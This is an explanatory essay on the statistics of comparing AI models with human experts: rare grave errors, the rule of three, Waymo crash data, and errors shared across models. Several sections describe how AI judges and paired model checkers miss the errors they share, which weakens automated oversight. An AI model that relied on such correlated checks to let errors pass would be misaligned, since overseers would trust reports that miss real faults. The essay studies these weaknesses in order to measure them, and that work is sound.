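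Software can now recognise AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with a simple prompt and no examples or tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts, about the same as the best commercial detector, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample that included human texts edited by AI, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that claims its model's work is indistinguishable from an expert's should therefore at least check whether other models can tell the two apart.

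### Changing one detail

An interrogator can also look for faults by asking the same question twice with one thing changed. Rewording a medical question without changing the facts should not change the answer. If the interrogator deletes the test result that a diagnosis depends on, a good doctor will ask for it, but a model that has learned the usual pattern might give the usual diagnosis anyway. Their answers to the original question would look equally good.

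Desai and colleagues used this method on the models they were testing as detectors. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. That is a poor argument, since a model can write about 1995. When Opus 5.5 used this argument on texts with human ideas but AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%, apparently because it was relying on a shortcut.

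To test whether the models relied on dates, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents and asked again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts about who wrote the prose and at most four about whose ideas they were, no more than when the researchers repeated the original prompt unchanged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller open model, changed 30 of its verdicts about the ideas, nearly all from human to AI. The test therefore found that DeepSeek depended heavily on dates and the other three models did not, even though Opus 5.5's explanations had suggested that it did.

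Repeating the original prompt was important in the experiment because models can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer alone doesn't prove that the changed detail caused it.

A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret unless people are tested with the same changes. In Hager and colleagues' transcripts, Opus 4.6 picked out the human 96% of the time when the AI witness had no persona, but only 59% of the time when it had one, a drop of 37 points. The human interrogators' accuracy fell by 29 points, from 69% to 40%, so people share most of this weakness.

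### What a successful or failed probe proves

A successful probe proves that two sources differ, but the difference may be irrelevant. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores a password. An interrogator who knows the password can expose any imitator by asking for it, however well the imitator does everything else. Similarly, a visiting surgeon who doesn't know the code to a hospital's staff room would fail a test that asked for it.

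The relevance of a fault also depends on where an organisation would use the model. The dosing model that misreads pounds could be dangerous in an American clinic that asks patients for their weight. In a hospital where every scale sends kilograms straight to the record, the same fault might never affect anyone.

Human experts also fail under hostile questioning. In the five-minute games, interrogators rejected the real humans competing with GPT-4.5 and its persona 73% of the time, although those people answered honestly. Failing an interrogation therefore does not prove that a witness is a machine. Professionals can also give bad answers to trick questions or miss a changed detail in a familiar case. If a model gets 30 out of 100 altered cases wrong, that is a reason to prefer experts if they get 5 wrong, but not if they also get 30 wrong. Because experts are expensive and have limited time,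 testers may be tempted to test only the model and assume that a professional would have seen through every trick.

One objection is that this standard is too lenient. An organisation might still want to know about a trick that fools both experts and a model, since it could warn its staff or redesign a form. This is a good reason to run the probe, but it doesn't show that experts are better than the model.

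A probe that finds no difference covers only the kinds of questions asked. The 15-minute games are good evidence that untrained people asking their own questions could not identify LLaMa, but much weaker evidence about interrogators who send nonsense or attempt jailbreaks. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate for that kind more precise but doesn't extend it to other kinds, so even a thousand referrals in pounds would not show whether the dosing model checks for allergies.

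Comparing two sources in every possible conversation would in principle rule out every difference, but Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that there is no good way to do this because there are infinitely many possible conversations. Their solution is to let an AI system choose the questions. When nine language models tried to expose one another as impostors, they asked scientific and logical questions more often than people do in Turing tests. These questions cover some of what human interrogators neglect, but an AI interrogator, too, can only find differences that its questions test for.

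## Errors too rare for a comparison to show

If a model writes exactly as an expert would except for one grave error in every 500 outputs, even a very skilled panel has almost no chance of telling the two apart. As before, H(x) is the probability that the expert produces output x. Write F(x) for the probability that a failure of the model takes the form x. The model fails with probability p and otherwise matches the expert, so

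M(x) = (1 − p) H(x) + p F(x)

For any set of outputs A, this gives

M(A) − H(A) = p (F(A) − H(A))

F(A) is at most 1 and H(A) is at least 0, so the difference is at most p. The total variation distance is the largest value of this difference over all choices of A, so it is also at most p.

For p = 1/500, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + 1/500), or 50.1%. By the earlier formula, researchers who look only at accuracy need about two million judgments to distinguish this from chance. Someone who looks for the failure itself in the model's outputs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 1,500 outputs, because the probability of seeing no failure in n outputs is (499/500)ⁿ.

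The accuracy test is so inefficient because, when half the outputs come from the expert, only one output in 1,000 is a failure. A rater who spots it has found a real difference, but that answer counts the same in the score as each of the other 999, which are guesses. If the failure were ten times rarer, inspection would require ten times as many outputs, but the accuracy test would require a hundred times as many judgments.

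These numbers hold only if the inspector recognises the failure. Peer reviewers found only about a third of the major errors that researchers had planted in papers. Inspectors who caught failures at that rate would need to check about 4,500 outputs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose someone inspects n outputs and finds no failures. The true failure rate might still be above zero, and its 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

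(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to studies from earlier sections and shows the most that each could have proved if someone had checked every model output for a particular failure and found none.

| Study | Sample | Failure rate could still be |
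|---|---|---|
| Swedish newspaper advice | 6 answers | 39% |
| UCSF discharge summaries | 100 summaries | 3.0% |
| GDPval | 220 tasks | 1.4% |
| Dutch discharge summaries | 292 summaries | 1.0% |

(The approximation is poor for six answers, so the first figure comes from the exact equation.)

Adding raters doesn't improve these bounds. Forty-three clinicians took part in the Swedish study, but the chatbot wrote only six answers. GDPval's three attempts at each task gave 660 outputs per model. If these were independent, the bound would be about 0.45%, but a model that makes an error in one attempt at a task may well repeat it in another.

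The UCSF study found a potential for permanent harm in one of the model's summaries. One failure in 100 puts the upper bound on the model's error rate at about 4.7%, while the physicians had no such failures, which puts theirs at 3%. This is almost no evidence about which of them makes such errors more often, because if their rates were equal, a single failure would be the model's half the time.

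### When one error outweighs hundreds of good outputs

A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the losing document has an ugly table or recommends a fatal dose. Average scores have a similar problem because the scale limits how low an output can score. If one output in 500 drops from 5 points to 1, the average falls by only 0.008 points.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an average GDPval task would take a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 at median wages. By their estimates, GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, so a firm that used its work unchecked would save nearly the whole $361. Over 500 tasks, it would save about $180,000. A single error that cost the firm that much, such as a missed flaw in a contract, would cancel the savings from all 500 tasks.

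The firm could easily miss this in a trial. A trial of 100 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such error, and the firm would then see only the $36,100 saving.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of having a professional review the work at $86. If the professional also redoes every task on which GPT-5's work isn't better, the total cost is about $307 per task, and the saving shrinks to $54. An error that occurs once in 500 tasks, and that the reviewer always misses, would then need to cost only $27,000 to cancel the saving. If the reviewer catches four out of five such errors, the break-even cost rises to $135,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

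### Counting the grave errors

When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. "Bad" meant unfit for use, and "catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

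GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings suggest that up to about 1.8% of its outputs, or 1 in 55, were catastrophic. The true rate could be higher if some of the winning outputs were catastrophic too, since nobody rated those for severity. At 1 in 55, the saving of $361 per task would disappear if each catastrophic error cost about $20,000.

The ratings can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the professionals, because nobody rated the professionals' work for severity. Some of their work that lost to GPT-5 may also have been catastrophic. Later models lose much less often than GPT-5, a 2025 model, but a model can win more comparisons by improving its ordinary work without making fewer catastrophic errors.

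The medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of severe errors. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. At least three physicians rated each of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases for the harm it could cause if wrongly taken or wrongly omitted. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

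In the first version, each of 31 models made at least one severe error in 9% to 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. In a mid-2026 revision with newer models, the range was 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would count as a severe error in 37% of the revision's cases, so every model was safer than no advice.

One case shows why a quick comparison might miss such errors. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a slower infusion, with three drugs to prevent another reaction and checks of her vital signs every 15 minutes. Gemini's plan is detailed and sounds careful, but the researchers present it as the weaker answer.

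These percentages describe the potential for harm if a doctor follows the advice and adds nothing to it. Wu and colleagues warn that the percentages are not estimates of how often patients would be harmed in practice. Their automated grader often counts an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it.

The human baselines in this work don't give a rate of severe errors either. In the first version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases. On a safety index that combines mild, moderate and severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The revision compares models with 101 physicians on a different combined score that weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one. This is better than counting all errors equally, but the researchers chose the weights to keep the ranking of models stable, and a patient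 might consider a severe error far more than 24 times worse than a mild one.

A benchmark of 100 cases can easily reveal errors that occur in 10% of cases, but not errors that occur in 0.2%. Wu and colleagues created ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 including the originals, but results for variants of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). The standard formula for correlated samples shows that the 1,100 provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases. A model that made no severe errors on them could therefore still have a severe error rate of about 2%.

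### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before they see it, because a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a safe answer in testing might produce a dangerous one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict what will happen over many more queries than they test:

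1. They take 100 to 1,000 queries and measure the probability p that the model responds to each one with the unwanted behaviour.
2. They select the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between this score and the logarithm of how rare such a high score is in the sample.
4. They extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the sample.

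The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. On this line, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Using base-10 logs, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

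Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all combinations of sample size and model, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

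Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 full answers to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers can adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. Someone also has to define the failure in advance and detect it automatically across thousands of answers. This is feasible for a dose above a known limit, but much harder for a bad argument in a legal brief.

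The method would also miss the error in the earlier example, where the model misreads pounds as kilograms. If a sample contains only referrals in kilograms, each has zero probability of failure, so there is no trend to extend. The method works for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but not for those that appear suddenly with an unusual input.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

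Driverless cars are a good example of how much evidence rare failures require, because the human failure rate is relatively well known. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as people. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

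| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the exact version of the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, companies can't prove by test driving alone that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

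*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters when a test would produce only a few failures. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a different formula, and it hardly affects the figure of 11 billion, since about 100 deaths would occur over that distance.

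Another objection is that developers already have some evidence before testing starts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, suggests asking how much the driving adds to that evidence. Suppose a developer is 90% sure from earlier work that a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and assumes that if this is wrong, it fails once in 500. After 500 uses without a failure, the developer can be about 96% sure. This reasoning is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on whether the developer had good grounds for the original 90%.

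Ten years after RAND's report, the robotaxi company Waymo has almost reached the report's lowest mileage threshold for deaths. It has data on 271.3 million driverless miles in five American cities through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. By these figures, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance.

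Waymo still doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles to find a significant difference. At RAND's rate for human drivers, about three people would die in 271 million miles, so even a record of zero deaths would just miss the 95% standard. Waymo's much lower rate of serious crashes is good but indirect evidence that its cars also cause fewer deaths.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, also found a large difference. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis covers only surface streets, not freeways, and combines many versions of the software because the data for any one version would be much weaker evidence. A hospital would have the same problem if it inspected thousands of outputs from a language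 model and then switched to a new version.

Waymo also has two advantages over anyone studying errors in expert documents. The first is that a serious crash is hard to overlook, and companies must report it to the authorities. If a discharge summary leaves out a blood thinner, the patient may have a stroke weeks later, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the summary. The second advantage is that police records show how often human drivers crash.

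### Experts make grave errors too

So far we have asked for proof that the model doesn't make rare grave errors, but few experts could prove this about themselves either. A lawyer who has written 300 contracts without a disastrous mistake could still make one in every 100. If both the expert and the model sometimes fail and their work is otherwise identical, the total variation distance is at most the larger of their two failure rates. A blind comparison would therefore be just as likely to miss the problem if the expert failed more often than the model.

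The model's failure rate may also be lower than the expert's. Waymo's cars have serious crashes, but far less often than human drivers do. Wu and colleagues respond to unease about medical AI by asking "compared with what?" They point out that many patients have little access to specialists, and that human error already causes much illness and death.

Human errors can also go unrecorded. Waymo cites a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for this. Researchers can't make a similar correction for contracts or discharge summaries without an estimate of how many grave errors go unnoticed. A comparison that counts every mistake by a model but only the reported mistakes of experts will make the experts look safer than they are.

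In the financial example, what matters is the difference between the two failure rates. If the model and the professional each make the $180,500 error once in 500 tasks, replacing the professional still saves $361 per task. If the professional makes it once in 250 tasks, the saving doubles to $722. (This counts only the average cost. A model used by thousands of firms might make the same error for all of them at once.)

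So it is a mistake to reject a model simply because it sometimes makes grave errors, but an organisation that claims the model makes fewer of them than experts do needs evidence. Suppose experts make a grave error once in 500 outputs, and the model makes one in 1,000. Under RAND's formula, researchers would have to inspect about 6,200 of the model's outputs to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. The formula relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate with so few failures, and an exact calculation gives about 9,700. If the model's rate were only 20% lower than the experts', researchers would need to inspect about 62,000. These figures assume that the experts' rate is already known, and measuring it would take thousands more inspections.

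Researchers can find grave errors by checking fewer cases if they know where those errors are likely. Suppose a model gets one prescription in 500 wrong, the errors are all in children's doses, and 2% of prescriptions are for children. The failure rate for children is then 10%, so checking 29 children's prescriptions gives a 95% chance of finding an error. Reaching the same chance with randomly chosen prescriptions would take about 1,500. Researchers can also give experts the same cases and compare their failure rate with the model's.

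Waymo has done something similar with simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations only cover situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes, so they can't reveal dangers in situations that people handle easily. A test built from experts' past mistakes has the same limitation.

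## Errors that many outputs share

A model and an expert can make equally many errors but differ in how those errors cluster. Suppose a hospital sends patients 1,000 letters a month, and on average ten contain a serious mistake, whether a model or an expert writes them. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 3, and nearly every month has between 2 and 20 such letters. If the errors in any two letters have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32.

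These figures come from the variance of the number of errors in n outputs, each of which is wrong with probability p:

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two outputs. It is 0 if an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With 1,000 letters, p = 1% and ρ = 0, the variance is np(1 − p) = 9.9, and the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 100.9, because each of the almost half a million pairs of letters adds a little to it. A model would have this correlation if, for example, it made no mistakes in ten months out of eleven and 110 in the other, perhaps because the laboratory had changed its forms.

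Raters who judge letters one at a time can't discover that the model's mistakes cluster within months. If the researchers draw each letter from a different month, every letter has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, whether a doctor or the model wrote it, and the total variation distance between the two sources can be zero for a single letter. The difference appears only among letters from the same month. Two letters from the same month both contain mistakes about once in 900 pairs if the model wrote them, compared with once in 10,000 if the errors are independent.

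Drawing all the letters from one month doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers would probably pick a good month and find no mistakes in 1,000 letters. The rule of three would then wrongly put the failure rate below 0.3%, because it assumes that errors are independent.

Majority votes also fail to correct errors that judges share. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single judge.

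Outputs can share errors because one model repeats a mistake, because different models make the same mistake, or because an AI checker misses mistakes that it would also make.

### One model, many copies

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to the Newsweek report *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions at the Highway 101 site. The company then paused freeway trips in its other markets.

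Three cars entering one closure could be a coincidence, or the closure may have been so badly marked that human drivers went in as well. Repeated incidents are better evidence of a shared fault. The DMV pointed to similar incidents on 18 May and to the corrective steps that followed (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The recall filing lists 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and no final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

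This is consistent with the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but a crash rate doesn't show whether the next hundred failures will be spread over several years or happen on the same afternoon. The consequences were shared too. All of Waymo's cars were taken off the freeway, which doesn't happen to other human drivers when one of them enters a closed lane.

Language models also repeat themselves, usually with less serious results. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the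 same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores are less striking than they seem, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

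Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers than models do. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Different models, same mistake

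If one model's copies share its faults, an organisation might hope for more variety from using models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
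|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

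But random choice is a weak baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so students would also tend to pick the same ones. And if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same answer, which could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same increase with a different measure. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the chance level is the agreement two independent models with the same accuracies would have. It also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty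 explained little of this. An error in the answer key would affect this measure too.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. Chen's 95% interval for the true rate of shared failure is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong.

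Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and any two of them are wrong together on 20, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.11. If all three miss the same 20 questions, the majority is wrong on those 20 and no judge gets any of them right. If each pair misses a different 20, the majority is wrong on 60, but on every question at least one judge is right.

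### A checker with the same blind spot

Organisations increasingly use one model to check another, which helps only if the checker detects the other model's errors. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets the other 40 questions wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, the weaker model scores 60 + 12 = 72 instead of the correct 60.

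Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. They found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong.

Choosing a judge from another company isn't enough to solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions,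 the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The automated judge that accepted far too many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects may be another example, since current agents have trouble using the software needed to do and inspect such work.

More judges add less than one would expect. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provides about as much information as this many independent judges:

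k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

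The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous, so errors were harder to define, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges.

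Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at the simplest kind of check, in which two models evaluate the same claim and nobody investigates unless they disagree. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

A checker's accuracy can matter more than who made it. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims by this formula. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

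The experiments covered 15 open models and five datasets. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models from different families presumably made more errors individually, which cancelled out the benefit of making different errors.

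### When everyone uses the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their 2021 paper *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

For example, suppose two firms are hiring and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter would recognise her 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. An algorithm would recognise her 80% of the time. The firms choose in random order, and a firm that doesn't recognise her hires someone else.

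| | Chance that firm 1 hires her | Chance that firm 2 hires her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Suppose two firms can each screen job candidates with their own recruiters or with the same algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They are then less likely to hire a strong candidate than if both had kept their recruiters, because if the algorithm overlooks her, both firms miss her. A blind comparison of individual decisions would show only that the algorithm is right more often.

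*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, compares the share of people whom every system rejects with the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, two independent algorithms with 80% accuracy would both overlook the outstanding applicant 4% of the time. If both firms used the same algorithm, they would both overlook the applicant 20% of the time. Each firm's error rate is 20% in either case, so measuring the firms separately wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

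Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When language models ranked the applicants, about 20% got none, even though the firms used different models. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and even perfect recruiters would all have rejected them.

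Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers on that paper, had argued earlier that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms still have to fill their vacancies, so about as many people get jobs, and those who receive several offers can choose their favorite. The simulation supported this. When all firms used the same model and each had one vacancy, successful applicants got jobs at firms they ranked higher. The firms were worse off, because the applicants whom human raters considered best were less likely to be hired. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies, which made correlated errors but were also more accurate.

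### Experts share mistakes too

Human experts also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines and fashions. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death. A second opinion would often have repeated that advice. It would therefore be unfair to compare a model's correlated errors with those of experts assumed to err independently.

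There is little data on how much experts' errors correlate. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets. But the annotators were crowd workers, not experts, and Kohli drew their labels from pooled results without tracking individuals. Kohli also treats the majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most annotators share isn't counted.

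Shared errors can also be easier to find and fix. In the hospital example, someone who discovers one faulty letter and checks the others from that month will find a mistake in about 11% of them, rather than 1%. Correcting the model once fixes the mistake in all its later letters, whereas changing the habits of every doctor who learned the wrong advice can take years. Similarly, a company can recall a whole fleet of driverless cars to correct a fault they share.

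This advantage depends on the fix working. Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after the company had taken corrective steps. A failed fix can leave the fault in every copy, and an update can introduce a new one in all of them at once.

### How a study could measure correlation

Most blind comparisons can't measure the correlation between experts' errors because they have only one human output per case. In the UCSF study of discharge summaries, for instance, each patient had one physician-written narrative. To find out whether a second physician would have left out the same drug, researchers need several experts to work separately on the same cases. They also need outputs from several models on those cases, and a way to identify errors that doesn't rely on majority opinion.

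The researchers can then calculate the correlation between each pair's errors and count the cases that everyone gets wrong. They should do this separately for the experts and the models, then compare the two groups. Some cases are hard for everybody, so a correlation above zero doesn't by itself prove that the models share a fault that the experts lack.

Such a study has to be large. If two sources each err on 10% of cases, detecting a correlation of 0.1 between their errors takes 800 to 1,000 cases. Rarer errors require more cases, although researchers need fewer if they combine many pairs of sources. They can also save effort by choosing cases likely to cause errors, but the correlation they find will then apply only to such cases.

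To find errors that one model repeats, researchers should collect its outputs over many weeks and software versions and record when it produced each one. They can also show raters batches of, say, 20 letters from the same source and month. A rater might then notice that all 20 recommend the same drug, even though the recommendation would look unremarkable in a single letter.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to detect shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In their example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The check therefore proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other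 4 pairs because in each, at least one model rejected the true claim, so its answers were wrong but consistent.

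## What passing says about capability

In 1972, psychiatrists failed to tell paranoid patients from a computer program that understood very little of what people said to it. Psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built the program, PARRY, to simulate how a paranoid patient responds to an interviewer. PARRY searched each typed sentence for patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and either raised one for mistrust. The program then picked a ready-made reply that suited the topic and the current levels of these variables. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or brought up a new one.

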